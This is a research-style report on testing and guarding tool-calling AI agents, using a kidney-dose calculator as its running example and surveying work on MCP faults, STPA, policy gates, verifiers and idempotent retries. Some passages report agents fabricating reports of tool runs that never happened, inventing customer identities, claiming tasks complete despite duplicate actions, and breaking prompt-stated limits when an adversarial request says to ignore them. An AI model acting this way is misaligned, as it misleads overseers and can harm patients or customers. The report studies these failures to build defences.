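*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapted the severity levels from a US military safety standard and assigns a response to each. An L1 failure compromises the whole process, so automated processing has to stop. An L2 failure produces materially wrong results, which a person must review before anyone relies on them. An L3 failure leaves the results degraded but usable, and periodic sampling is enough. Software can handle L4 failures by itself. The changed field is rated L1 because it affects every patient at once. A hospital might well rate the pounds error just as high, since an overdose can kill a single patient.

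In the pounds row, the calculator works correctly, because 90.9 is the right answer for a woman who weighs 132 kg. The harm comes later, when a clinician prescribes a full dose of a drug that Mrs K clears slowly. An FMEA limited to the calculator's own behaviour would omit this row.

An analyst often has to split one failure mode into several. Entering weight in pounds and entering creatinine in the wrong unit are both unit errors, but the creatinine error is easier to catch. Entering Mrs K's 106 µmol/L as mg/dL gives a clearance of 0.5, which most clinicians would question, and an upper limit on creatinine would block the entry. No sensible limit on weight would block 132 lb entered as kilograms, because some patients do weigh 132 kg.

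Classic FMEA rates each failure mode for severity, occurrence and detection, and many teams multiply the three scores to rank the modes. In this example, scores run from 1 to 10, and a high detection score means the failure is hard to notice. With invented scores, the timeout might get 3 × 6 × 1 = 18 and the pounds error 9 × 3 × 9 = 243. Most teams' occurrence scores for a new tool are guesses too, because nobody knows yet how often clinicians will leave out the unit. The ranking can still be useful if the order stays the same when a guess is wrong. With an occurrence score of 1, the pounds error would still get 81, above the timeout's 18.

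Each row should lead to at least one test. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, a guideline from Amazon's cloud-computing division, advises teams to catalogue failure modes in three groups, with a named owner for each: failures of components the agent depends on, breakdowns in coordination, and disruptions of the business process. The tests run on every change to the agent and block a release if failure handling gets worse. After each production incident, the team adds a new scenario. According to AWS, teams most often miss business-process disruptions, because the agent's code is intact and every service responds. An example would be a laboratory that switches its units from mg/dL to µmol/L.

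### Failures that raise no error

The timeout and the missing weight are signalled failures, which the tool reports as errors. The other four rows are silent failures, in which the tool reports success but its result is wrong, missing or misleading. Most failure handling reacts only to errors, so it misses silent failures such as the clearance of 90.9. A retry starts when a call returns an error, an alarm goes off when the error rate rises, and a negative test checks for an error message.

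Silent failures therefore need separate tests that check the content of responses reported as successful. A developer can test a signalled failure by cutting the connection and checking that an error appears, but testing a silent one requires a test oracle, which is a way to determine what the response should have contained.

FHIR is a standard for exchanging health records. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) points out that one malformed search parameter can return an empty result without any error. If a tool searches for a patient's creatinine results with such a parameter, the empty list looks exactly like the reply for a patient whose creatinine has never been measured, which gives the model little sign that the search failed. A test that only checks for a valid list would pass. A better test searches a frozen copy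 of the database for a patient with three results and requires the tool to return all three. A second test sends the malformed parameter and requires an error.

Developers can turn some silent failures into signalled ones. For the changed output field, one line in the formatter can raise an error when the field is missing. Catching the stale creatinine value takes more work because the calculator's schema has no argument for the sample date. Someone has to add one and decide how old a sample can be.

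### Faults in real tool servers

Two research groups have collected the faults that developers report in MCP servers. Both worked from public discussions on GitHub, sorted the faults by hand, and then surveyed practitioners.

In *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) started with 473 actively maintained projects and selected the 200 with the most fault-related discussions. They searched these for MCP terms, read the 2,016 matching threads, and confirmed 833 faults. The faults come from at most 177 projects, although the abstract gives only the starting figure of 473. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) started with 279 projects that use MCP's Python library. A language model picked out the bug reports, a clustering program grouped 3,282 of them by topic, and the researchers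 read the 407 that concerned MCP. They set aside 24 whose authenticity or cause they could not determine and gave the rest 419 labels, because some reports described more than one fault.

| | Owotogbe and colleagues | Taraghi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | At most 177 | Up to 279 |
| Faults | 833 | 419 labels |
| Largest categories | Tools (23.0%), data and schemas (17.6%), state and configuration (17.2%) | Between server and tool (31.7%), between server and host (28.6%), server setup (27.4%) |
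| Survey responses | 55 | 41 |
| Fault type that most respondents had met | Tool execution (73%) | Tool response handling (66.7%) |

The categories look different partly because Taraghi and colleagues sorted faults by where they arose or where developers fixed them. A missing software package can therefore fall into any of their three largest categories. The category depends on whether the missing package stops the server, stops one tool, or keeps the host (the application that runs the model and connects to the server) from launching the server.

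The surveys agree that many faults occur after a tool has run, while its result is on the way back to the model. Owotogbe and colleagues found that 67% of respondents had encountered such faults. Taraghi and colleagues found almost the same share for tool response handling, even though it accounts for only 18 of their 419 labels. Across all fault types, the number of GitHub reports correlates with the share of practitioners affected (0.59), but the two can differ widely, as they do for tool response handling.

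Common faults can also be less severe than rarer ones. About 65% of the practitioners surveyed by Taraghi and colleagues had encountered documentation faults, and 8% rated such faults critical. Only 27% had encountered a tool that failed to register properly or that the host could not find, but 32% rated that critical, the highest share for any fault. This supports FMEA's practice of scoring severity and occurrence separately.

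Neither survey is strong evidence about how common a fault is, because so few people responded. Owotogbe and colleagues invited about 1,200 developers and 4.6% replied, while Taraghi and colleagues collected 10,756 email addresses and received 41 valid responses. The average in the abstract by Owotogbe and colleagues, 20 out of 27 fault subcategories per respondent, also looks wrong, because their table shows an average of 44%, or about 12. The error may come from the questionnaire's 45 provisional items, since 44% of 45 is about 20.

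Owotogbe and colleagues also found that many of the faults produced well-formed responses. Sometimes the server returned a success message after the tool had failed. In one project, a search for notes linked by `part-of` worked, but the same search with `part_of` returned nothing, even though matching notes existed. Another server returned program code split into single characters, one per line, in a valid message. Taraghi and colleagues have a small category (five labels) for operations that were logged as successful but had no effect. Owotogbe and colleagues do not count the silent failures, so their share of the 833 is unknown. They conclude that tests have to check the content of responses, not just look for crashes and error messages.

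Developers can use these taxonomies as checklists for the connection between a tool and a model, but the taxonomies help much less with the tool's own calculations, because both groups deliberately filtered out ordinary bugs. Of the 3,282 bug reports that Taraghi and colleagues grouped, 2,875 did not concern MCP, and a report of a wrong constant in the kidney formula would probably have been among them. Someone who knows the formula still has to write the rows of the table that cover calculation errors.

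### Harm without a broken part

FMEA is used to find parts that fail, but Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents also happen when every part meets its requirements. In one of their examples, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The device worked as its makers intended, but cars parked on a moving ferry also move with their engines off, so it disabled rental cars on Washington state's car ferries. The cars could not drive off at the port, and the ferries had to wait until enough tow trucks arrived.

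The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is closer to what can happen in an agent. The lander's software had to shut down the engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors gave a false signal, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces such errors to the process model, the controller's internal record of the state of what it controls. The software responded correctly to its process model, but the model wrongly showed that the lander had touched down. Likewise, an agent whose conversation contains last week's creatinine value can use every tool correctly and still give the wrong dose.

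STPA has four steps. First, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For the kidney agent, a loss would be harm to a patient from a wrong dose, and a hazard would be the clinician having a clearance that does not match the patient's present condition. The analysts invert the hazard to get a constraint, which is that the clearance must match. Second, they draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback comes back. Third, they ask how each command could lead to a hazard. Fourth, they ask why that might happen.

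*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways in which a command can be hazardous. If the model is the controller and its tool calls are the commands, they could look like this:

- **A necessary command is absent.** After a new blood test, the model repeats the earlier clearance without calling the calculator.
- **The command itself is unsafe.** The model calls the calculator for a patient whose creatinine is unstable.
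- **The timing is wrong.** The model calls the calculator before today's laboratory result has arrived.
- **The command stops too soon or continues too long.** The model reads the first page of laboratory results and ignores the rest.

All four can happen with a calculator that passes every unit test. An FMEA could include them, but only if the analyst treats the model's choices as a function that can fail.

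Leveson and Thomas, both leading proponents of STPA, report that in all the comparisons made so far, it found every scenario that FMEA and similar methods found, along with many others, and at a lower cost. Those comparisons predate LLM agents. Some newer evidence suggests that STPA also finds unusual problems in software built around a language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied it to an LLM-assisted tool for safety analysis. The hazards it found included a model call that is never logged and a report emailed before validation errors are resolved.

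### From hazards to rules that a program can check

An STPA produces requirements in ordinary language, which a program cannot enforce. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, work through the steps needed to make such requirements enforceable for an agent that resolves calendar clashes using `list_events`, `update_event` and `send_email`. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the participants, and the email reveals the appointment even though no tool has malfunctioned.

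The analysis begins with what the people affected value. The user values privacy and the other participants value timely communication, so a leak of private information and a late notice both count as losses. The researchers then ask what the agent could do to cause each loss, and write a requirement to prevent it. The requirements are that notification emails contain only essential details of the event, with no private reasons unless the user authorises it, and that the agent promptly notify all the other attendees after every change.

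Words like "private" and "promptly" are still too vague for a program, so the next step restates both requirements in terms of data and tool calls:

- **Data flow:** Event details are private to people who are not attending, and anything derived from private data is at least as private. No call to `send_email` may contain data that is private to the recipient.
- **Sequence:** Directly after each call to `update_event`, the agent must call `send_email` once for every attendee.

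Before a call runs, a program outside the model could check it against these rules. Doshi and colleagues propose four responses: block the call, require a further call, allow the call without asking the user, or ask the user to confirm.

The words "derived from" cause the most trouble. After the agent calls `list_events`, the model's input includes the whole calendar, so anything it writes afterwards could draw on the medical appointment. The most cautious policy that Doshi and colleagues mention blocks all emails after `list_events`. This would prevent the leak but also block the notifications that the sequence rule requires, assuming the agent has to list the events to find the clash. A more flexible option hides unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

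The data-flow rule also depends on labels. The appointment has to be marked as private for a program to protect it, and MCP provides only optional hints of this kind. Doshi and colleagues want servers to label every tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how trustworthy its output is. If a server wrongly labels the appointment as public, the check will let it through.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea by describing the agent, its tools and the rules in Alloy, a formal modelling language whose analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found a sequence that leaked private data when the rules were left out, and found none when they were included. The rules still allowed harmless sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and notifying the participants. This is a stronger result than any number of successful test runs,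 but it applies only to the formal model and to sequences up to the fixed length. They had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules in a real agent.

The same approach would work for the kidney agent. A data-flow rule could require that the creatinine in every call to the calculator comes from the laboratory tool's output, and a sequence rule could require a fresh laboratory lookup before each calculation. Neither rule would catch Mrs K's weight in pounds. That would need a separate rule about where weights come from.

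### Enumerating risky sequences of calls

An analyst can think through the call sequences that three tools allow. Thirty tools allow 900 sequences of two calls and 810,000 of four, before accounting for different user requests. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a language model enumerate them.

The mapping has two phases. First, the model lists realistic sequences of calls for a given set of tools and describes how each could end badly. The agent can fail when it looks something up (a search finds two patients called Mrs K and the agent picks one without asking), when it acts (it uses a value that has since changed), or when it should verify the outcome (it never checks whether the action took effect). In the second phase, the model turns each failure pattern into concrete test cases with different users, such as a finance director running a payroll or a charity's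 treasurer paying out grants. The main experiment used 25 patterns with 20 cases each, or 500 for each set of tools. In one case, an agent replied to the correct email about an invoice but took the payment link from a different, possibly malicious, email.

Chen and colleagues used these cases to measure how much existing safety benchmarks miss. They assumed that a benchmark covers a danger if a rule learned from the benchmark prevents it. They had a language model write a "must" or "must not" rule for each benchmark case, then reduced the rules to a compact set that prevented all the benchmark's unsafe cases. They added these rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and ran the generated cases. The uncovered rate is the share of all generated cases that remain unsafe with every rule in place. For an email agent running on GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 56.4% (282 of 500 cases).

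The headline figure, that benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe behaviour uncovered, depends heavily on the model. In the main experiment, which used three older models, the uncovered rate ranged from 5.6% to 78.0%. In a later test on five sets of tools, it was 27.8–46.4% for Qwen3-32B and 6.6–13.4% for GPT-5, which is now more than a year old.

That spread shows a weakness in the measure. On the same benchmark, the rate for the banking tools was 37.2% with Qwen3-32B and 6.6% with GPT-5. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rates partly to its better ability to apply the rules to new cases. A high rate can therefore mean either that the benchmark missed a danger or that the model failed to follow a rule that covers it. The rate also depends on the judge. With a second language model as judge, the rate for the same email cases was 45.8% instead of 56.4%.

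The uncovered rate rose as the researchers generated more cases and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues do not claim that this plateau means the list is nearly complete, because the number of possible unsafe interactions is unlimited. A plateau can also occur when the model writing the cases stops producing new kinds of cases.

### What a map leaves out

A team's map contains only the failure modes that a person or model has identified, whatever method the team used to compile it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) describes an easily overlooked failure mode in which a call changes on its way from the model to the tool. Suppose a gateway between them rounds Mrs K's creatinine from 1.2 to 1. The calculator returns 49.6, which is correct for the rounded value but on the wrong side of the cutoff at 45. An FMEA with rows only for the model and the calculator would miss this failure.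 An STPA would find it only if the analyst had included the gateway in the control structure.

Such a failure is also hard to diagnose afterwards. Analyses that read only the call and its result, without the input to each intermediate program, attribute it to the model. The paper compared its own method with language-model judges that work from such logs. On kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, the judges scored at most 0.04 and the paper's method scored 0.77.

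A map also does not show how often each failure happens in use. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that their counts describe the discussions they read, not how common the faults are. A team can count its own timeouts from its logs, but not its silent failures, which are logged as successes.

Even close monitoring can miss failures that are certainly present. Boston and colleagues planted errors in the documents that an early-stage auditing agent had to check, and ran the agent 220 times. Their monitors produced more than 10,000 findings but could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because a defect in how the agent's stages fitted together affected every run and hid everything else. A hospital would not know in advance which of its agent's answers were wrong, so it would have to recheck a random sample of them against the patients' records to learn how often the clearance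 was wrong.

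## What do guardrails and operational limits add?

During use, a guardrail checks the call the model has just made and can block or correct it, whereas unit tests run before release on inputs the test writer chose. Guardrails often enforce operational limits, which are stated bounds on a tool's use, such as a valid input range, a time limit or a maximum number of calls. A hazard analysis can supply the rules, but someone still has to turn each one into code.

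The kidney calculator needs only some of these checks, because it returns a number and changes nothing. To illustrate the others, suppose the agent also has a tool called `order_drug`, which sends a prescription to the hospital pharmacy.

### Schema, units and ranges

The schema check comes first and costs almost nothing. It stops malformed calls, but a number in the wrong unit still fits the schema.

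A range check stops one of the two unit errors described earlier. Suppose the model passes Mrs K's creatinine of 106 µmol/L as 106 mg/dL. Without the check, the calculator would return a clearance of (140 − 70) × 60 ÷ (72 × 106) × 0.85 = 0.47 mL/min. Limits of 0.3 and 25 mg/dL stop the call before the calculator runs. The error message can give the permitted range and suggest that the value may be in µmol/L, so the model has a good chance of correcting the call.

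The other error is harder to stop. If the model passes her weight of 132 pounds as 132 kilograms, a range check of 30 to 200 kg accepts the value, and the result is (140 − 70) × 132 ÷ (72 × 1.2) × 0.85 = 90.9 mL/min instead of 41.3.

A wrong unit multiplies the value by a fixed factor, 88.4 for creatinine and 2.2 for weight. A range check catches every such error only if that factor is larger than the upper limit divided by the lower limit. For creatinine, this ratio is 83 (25 ÷ 0.3), so even the lowest permitted value lands above the range when the unit is wrong. For weight, the ratio is 6.7 (200 ÷ 30), so the check catches the error only in patients who weigh more than 200 pounds (91 kg). A range narrow enough to catch every case, such as 45 to 99 kg, would reject many real patients.

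An explicit unit field is one way to catch the weight error. The developer replaces `weight_kg` with two arguments, `weight` and `weight_unit`, and allows the unit to be "kg", "lb" or "not stated". If the model passes 132 and "lb", the calculator converts the weight to 59.9 kg and returns 41.2 mL/min. If the model passes "not stated", the calculator returns an error with an instruction to ask the clinician. But the model fills in the unit field too, and it may enter "kg" because hospitals usually use kilograms.

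A check against the patient's record does not depend on how the model interpreted the request. Code looks up Mrs K's last recorded weight, say 60.3 kg, and rejects any value more than 20% away from it. The check can still fail if the model has identified the wrong patient, or if a nurse once entered pounds in the record's kilogram field and the submitted weight has the same error. It will also block some correct calls for patients who have gained or lost a lot of weight, so the clinician needs a way to confirm the new value.

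### Preconditions on state

A tool call can have valid arguments and still be wrong when it is made, for example because the patient's creatinine is changing fast. Before `order_drug` runs, code could check that the patient has no recorded allergy to the drug.

Many tools that change records have no such checks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied this problem in τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. The benchmark's airline agent receives a written policy on matters such as cancellations and baggage, but the tools do not enforce it. The cancellation tool may check only that the booking exists, then cancel it even if the fare is non-refundable. When the agent was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, 78% of the observed failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

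The remedy tested is a gate, a short function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, and returns "allow" or "reject". It changes no data and uses no language model. If it rejects a call, the tool does not run, and the model receives the reason so it can try something else. The four gates tested blocked ineligible cancellations, baggage changes that violated policy, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent had not yet read.

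Across 50 tasks with five attempts each, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks on which all five attempts succeeded rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, on which success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, the change was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, also attempted forbidden changes, and the same gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody repeated that run.

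Reddy and colleagues also audited each gate, along with a fifth that they left out of the main suite. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also omits the call.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Blocked correctly | Change in success rate without this gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before writing | 90 | 78% | +3 points |
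| Baggage allowance | 42 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy (left out) | 18 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. The passenger gate never blocked a legitimate call but still did not raise the success rate, so preventing violations does not necessarily help agents complete tasks.

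The cancellation gate's most impressive result came on a task in which the user gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate checks the database rather than the user's claims. With it, the agents handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 without gates.

This study has two weaknesses that matter for anyone copying the method. The researchers wrote the gates from the policy and evaluated them on the same tasks, and they did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have achieved some of the same gain. The basic finding is still convincing, because the gates helped only where the tools did not already enforce the rules. In the benchmark's retail tasks, whose tools have their own checks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because a bug in one gate blocked corrected calls. If a developer controls the tool, the best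 place for such a rule is inside it.

### Permission

A permission check compares the call with what this user may see or do. A ward clerk's request for Mrs K's psychiatric notes can be well formed even if the clerk isn't allowed to see them. The US National Security Agency's security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), concludes that secure defaults have to come from careful implementation, clearer specifications and good validation tools.

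Writing permission rules as code is laborious, so *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a written policy into a Python function and a set of formal constraints. After automatic tests, a program verifier tries to prove that if the stated conditions hold when the function starts, the promised conditions hold when it ends. If the proof fails, the model revises its work. In use, the function approves or denies each action before the agent carries it out.

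In one test, VeriGuard made the right decision on every request to an agent that answers questions about intensive-care patients from ten databases, where each staff role may see only certain data. In a second benchmark, which bars certain users from certain actions on websites, VeriGuard caught 99% of the forbidden actions with GPT-4o, but about 9% of its denials were mistakes.

The proof shows only that the function satisfies its constraints. Miculicich and colleagues say that a person has to check whether those constraints match the hospital's policy, because a language model wrote them. A language model also extracts the function's arguments from the agent's text each time. If it records a clerk's role as "physician", the proven function will approve the wrong request.

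### Limits on time and number of calls

A time limit stops a hung tool from holding up the agent, and a call limit stops an agent that keeps making calls without progress. In one of the airline tasks, the gate kept rejecting the agent's calls, and the agent never found a permitted alternative and failed all five attempts. A cap of three rejections would have handed the customer to a person sooner, though it would not have solved the task.

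Raising a limit often achieves little. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran agents on an earlier version of the same customer-service benchmark and, for the retail tasks, varied the maximum number of turns in a conversation from 10 to 80. Raising the maximum from 15 to 30 increased the success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it further added nothing.

They also allowed three attempts at each action, with a verifier approving or rejecting each one. After a third rejection, their system carried out the last proposal anyway so that the experiment could continue. This happened in only 28 conversations, and in those the verifier rejected all three attempts for the same reason, so more attempts would probably have failed too. A system that handles real pharmacy orders has to refuse by default after the last failed attempt.

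### Retrying without repeating the action

The agent can call the kidney calculator again if it times out, but repeating a timed-out `order_drug` call could give Mrs K the drug twice, because the pharmacy may already have the first order. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. The service carries out each key's request at most once and returns the original outcome for any repeat.

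In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) state that a retry is justified only when the service guarantees that repeating the request with the same key will have no further effect, or when there is proof that the original attempt ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. An empty search for the order is not proof, because the request may still be in a queue or the search may be a few minutes behind.

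*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents accidentally repeat actions. The study used six simulated services, such as billing, email and software deployment, and introduced controlled faults. A ledger recorded every action that took effect, so the grading did not rely on the agent's report. Most of the 25,930 runs used a simple agent program with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Some of the models also ran in commercial agent programs.

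In the textbook case, where an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the stronger models checked whether it had gone through before retrying and repeated it in only 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in transit, they checked, found nothing, and retried, which produced a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, which gives the agent no error to react to, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs.

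Li proves that more careful checking cannot solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose an order without a key times out. If the pharmacy never received it, an agent that always gets the job done must send it again within some time T. If the pharmacy did receive it but takes longer than T to process it, every search before the retry returns the same results as if the order had never arrived, so the agent still sends it again. Any delay longer than T plus the time a new order takes to appear in searches therefore causes a duplicate.

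Waiting helps only if the maximum delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking performed the action exactly once in 99% of runs. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, a program that waited an hour did so in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. Using keys, with code to attach them automatically, achieved this in 94% of runs and took a minute and a half.

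Agents usually use keys when they can. After Li changed the services so that every action that needed a key accepted one, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. Code outside the model should therefore create the key once and reuse it on retries.

Other safeguards helped less, and some did harm. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) proposes a wrapper around each tool that checks whether the intended change has happened before it retries. The paper reports far fewer duplicates with a small Gemini model on two tasks. Li built a similar wrapper, which slightly helped the weakest of four models but did not help the stronger ones, because they already checked. Client software commonly resends any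 timed-out request by default, before the model sees an error. This default cut the share of runs with exactly the right actions from 72% to 50%. In another setup, when GPT-6 Sol was told that the software would check before any retry, it asked a human operator for help less often, and its duplicate rate for delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

The wording around a key can also matter. Liu and colleagues gave models the valid key and, on a separate line, a second key that was useless for the request. GPT-5.6 Luna made a safe retry in 10 of 40 trials when the second key was labeled a "candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was labeled an "alternative key string". Two larger models from the same family made a safe retry in all 40 trials with either label.

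A developer who relies on other people's MCP servers cannot assume that a retry is safe. The protocol lets a server label a tool as idempotent, meaning safe to repeat, but Li notes that the label is only a hint. The agent's final answer also gives little warning of a duplicate, since the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had one.

### Checks on the result

Code can inspect a tool's result before the model reads it. For the kidney calculator, it could reject a negative clearance, but it would accept 90.9 because that is an ordinary value. Comparing the result with Mrs K's previous clearance, say 43 last month, would flag it. After an action, the code has to check the record's contents as well as its existence. Mansoor and colleagues give the example of an invoice whose row is in the database but lacks required fields.

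An even more basic check is whether a tool ran at all. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with such a check at the Advanced Photon Source, a US research facility that produces very bright X-rays. Scientists there record how a sample scatters the X-rays, and turning the raw detector images into usable data takes more than twenty programs and about a hundred settings. APEXA does this processing from a plain-language request. A single model calls 61 tools on three MCP servers for general operations, crystallography and motor control.

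The model reaches these tools through a gateway that sometimes drops a call without reporting it. When the researchers asked for a comparison of two calibrations, models wrote complete reports on commands that had never run, including a table of measurements, file sizes and a statement that two files were identical. APEXA guards against this with ordinary code outside the model. If a reply contains the text of a tool call but no tool ran in that turn, the code withholds the reply and makes the model retry in the correct format. After repeated failures, the user gets a message that nothing ran. Models write tool calls in slightly different formats, so APEXA also has a parser that recognises the variants.

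In one case the agent needed a file describing a crystal's structure but could not download it, because nobody had configured the access key for the database. No tool's output included the file's location, so APEXA reported the missing file and did not run the analysis. Tripathi and colleagues give examples like this but don't report how often the guard steps in. As they describe it, the trigger would not fire if the model wrote a report without attempting a call, or if one tool ran and the gateway dropped the call to another.

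APEXA can also move the motors that position equipment in the X-ray beam, where a bad command can cause damage. Before any command goes out, the motor server makes five checks:

- The target position is within the permitted range.
- The motor is not at a limit switch, the physical sensor at the end of its travel.
- A single move covers no more than half of the full range.
- The speed is within bounds.
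- A continuous movement has a maximum duration.

The researchers wrote 50 scenarios designed to provoke an unsafe movement, such as a request to ignore all limits and move to position 999. They ran each one with four models on a simulated motor controller. None of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command when the checks were in code, but 15 did when the same rules were only in the prompt, and every model failed at least once. Nine of the 15 were oversized moves and four were targets out of range.

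The zero is expected, because the code blocks these commands whatever the model writes. It confirms that the checks work on the hazards they were designed to catch. The 15 failures are more informative, since they show that capable models sometimes break clear numerical rules in the prompt. They come from a single run, so the exact rate is uncertain.

Tripathi and colleagues also warn about their own guard. In the last stage of the analysis, a program adjusts a model of the crystal until it fits the data, starting from a structure that the agent selects. If the program can only find answers close to its starting point, it may report success and return almost the same value it began with, even though the data did not determine that value. Starting from several structures would reveal this, because each run would end near its own starting point. The researchers scored this stage only on whether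 the agent completed the task. APEXA does check the result of calibration, an earlier stage, and rejected two calibrations with physically impossible geometry.

### What blocking costs

Blocking a call prevents harm but does not complete the task. Sah and colleagues measured both safety and task completion in 2,970 conversations with two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In some versions, the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that approved or rejected each action. They counted a success as safe only if the agent broke no rules.

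For GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, the verifier caught 94.1% of the rule-breaking proposals, but the safe success rate rose only from 0% to 0.6%, and overall success stayed at about 21%. The highest safe success rate in any setting was 5.3%. The versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for). This extra token use is the "tax" in the title.

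Sah and colleagues attribute the low rates mainly to agents that cannot find a permitted alternative after a rejection. Their figures suggest that the verifier was also at fault. In more than 95% of cases, it rejected only one proposal before accepting the next. And in almost 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations, the agent used invented details, such as a made-up customer identity. In one conversation without a verifier, the customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. Sah and colleagues propose checking in code that every identifier has appeared in an earlier tool result. That would test blocking better than a verifier that shares the agent's weaknesses. Results from such small models may also not apply to current ones.

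How a guardrail responds to a violation strongly affects how many tasks the agent completes. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses on a benchmark of attacks against agents, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ending the whole task and blocking only the offending action both stopped every attack, but no tasks succeeded with the first response and 38.1% succeeded with the second. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan raised task success to 62.1%, but let 11.9% of attacks through. Blocking the suspicious tool call and asking for a new plan worked best, stopping every attack and completing 63.3% of tasks.

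*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and checks the plan before the agent acts. For example, given a request to cancel a flight and refund the customer, a model assembles a plan from ready-made procedures for both tasks. A program verifier then checks every path through the plan against a set of rules. If one path cancels the booking without checking whether the customer has already flown, the verifier reports this and the model repairs the plan. While the plan runs, a monitor checks each call against the same rules. If it blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for a permitted next step. The monitor also compares each result with what the tool is supposed to return, and stops the run if they do not match.

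On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria's agents broke none of the rules, while other methods avoided violations on at most 93% of tasks. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% with the best alternative. On average, Soteria's success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative.

These figures make the advantage look more certain than it is. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer chances to repair a plan, Soteria completed 50.8% of airline tasks and a simpler monitor called AgentSpec completed 48.0%, with overlapping margins of error. When He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time with the same model, verifying the plan reduced violations from 13 to 10, and only adding Soteria's monitor brought them to zero.

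Soteria also costs more in conversations, because it makes a new plan at each turn. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost 80 cents instead of 32. On tasks that began with a single request and needed only one plan, the cost fell from 97 cents to 43, partly because the agent wasted fewer steps.

### What the guarantees depend on

A guardrail in code can guarantee that a particular kind of call never runs, but only if the rule is right. The baggage gate enforced its rule consistently and was wrong 95% of the time. He and colleagues formalised 98 rules with a language model's help and checked them by hand, but when they audited the results, they still found rules that were missing or wrongly written. Their count of zero violations covers only those 98 rules, not requirements that nobody wrote down. Guardrails therefore need unit tests, both for calls they must block and for calls they must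 let through. For the weight check, one test would confirm that entering 132 for Mrs K is rejected, and another that entering 61 returns a result.

The guarantee also requires every call to go through the check. APEXA's limits are in the server that commands the motors, so they apply whichever model sends the request. If a hospital instead puts the allergy check in one agent's code, a second agent that connects to the same pharmacy server bypasses it. The check can also crash. Reddy and colleagues let the call proceed when this happens, so that a programming error doesn't block customers, but a drug order should wait for a person.

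Even if every call is checked correctly, the result can be out of date by the time the action happens. If a nurse records an allergy between the check and the order, the order still goes through. Developers can prevent this by having the database treat the check and the order as a single step, so that nothing can change between them. This works only if the allergies and orders are in the same database. If the allergies are in the hospital's system and the orders go to an outside pharmacy, the pharmacy has to make its own check.

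## Can a correct tool still be called wrongly?

Suppose the kidney calculator has passed every unit test and rejects every value outside its limits. Before it runs, the model chooses it from a list and writes its four arguments. If the model chooses a different calculator, or enters 73 as the age of a 70-year-old, the code works as its developer intended, but the clinician still gets a wrong answer.

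### An early list of calling errors

Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024) sorted such mistakes into seven types in *TOOLSCAN*. They gave 13 language models 150 requests on subjects such as films, patents and sport, with a list of functions for each subject. They then compared the models' calls with sequences that people had marked as correct. Some of the examples below come from their tests, and the rest are invented.

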